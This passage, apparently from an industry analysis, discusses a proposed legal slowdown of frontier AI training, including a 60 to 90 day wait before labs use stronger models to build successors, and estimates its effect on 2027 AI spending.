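Platformonomics named a deliberate slowdown as one other risk to its $1 trillion forecast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training runs. It would also make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

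A wait of that length would probably have little effect on spending in 2027. Laboratories would still need chips to serve customers, and the cloud companies have already ordered much of the equipment. Even if the wait delayed the whole spending trend by 90 days, the five companies would spend about $1.16 trillion in 2027 instead of $1.32 trillion, still slightly more than the September consensus. A government that blocked large training runs could reduce spending much more, because companies would have less reason to build the largest clusters.
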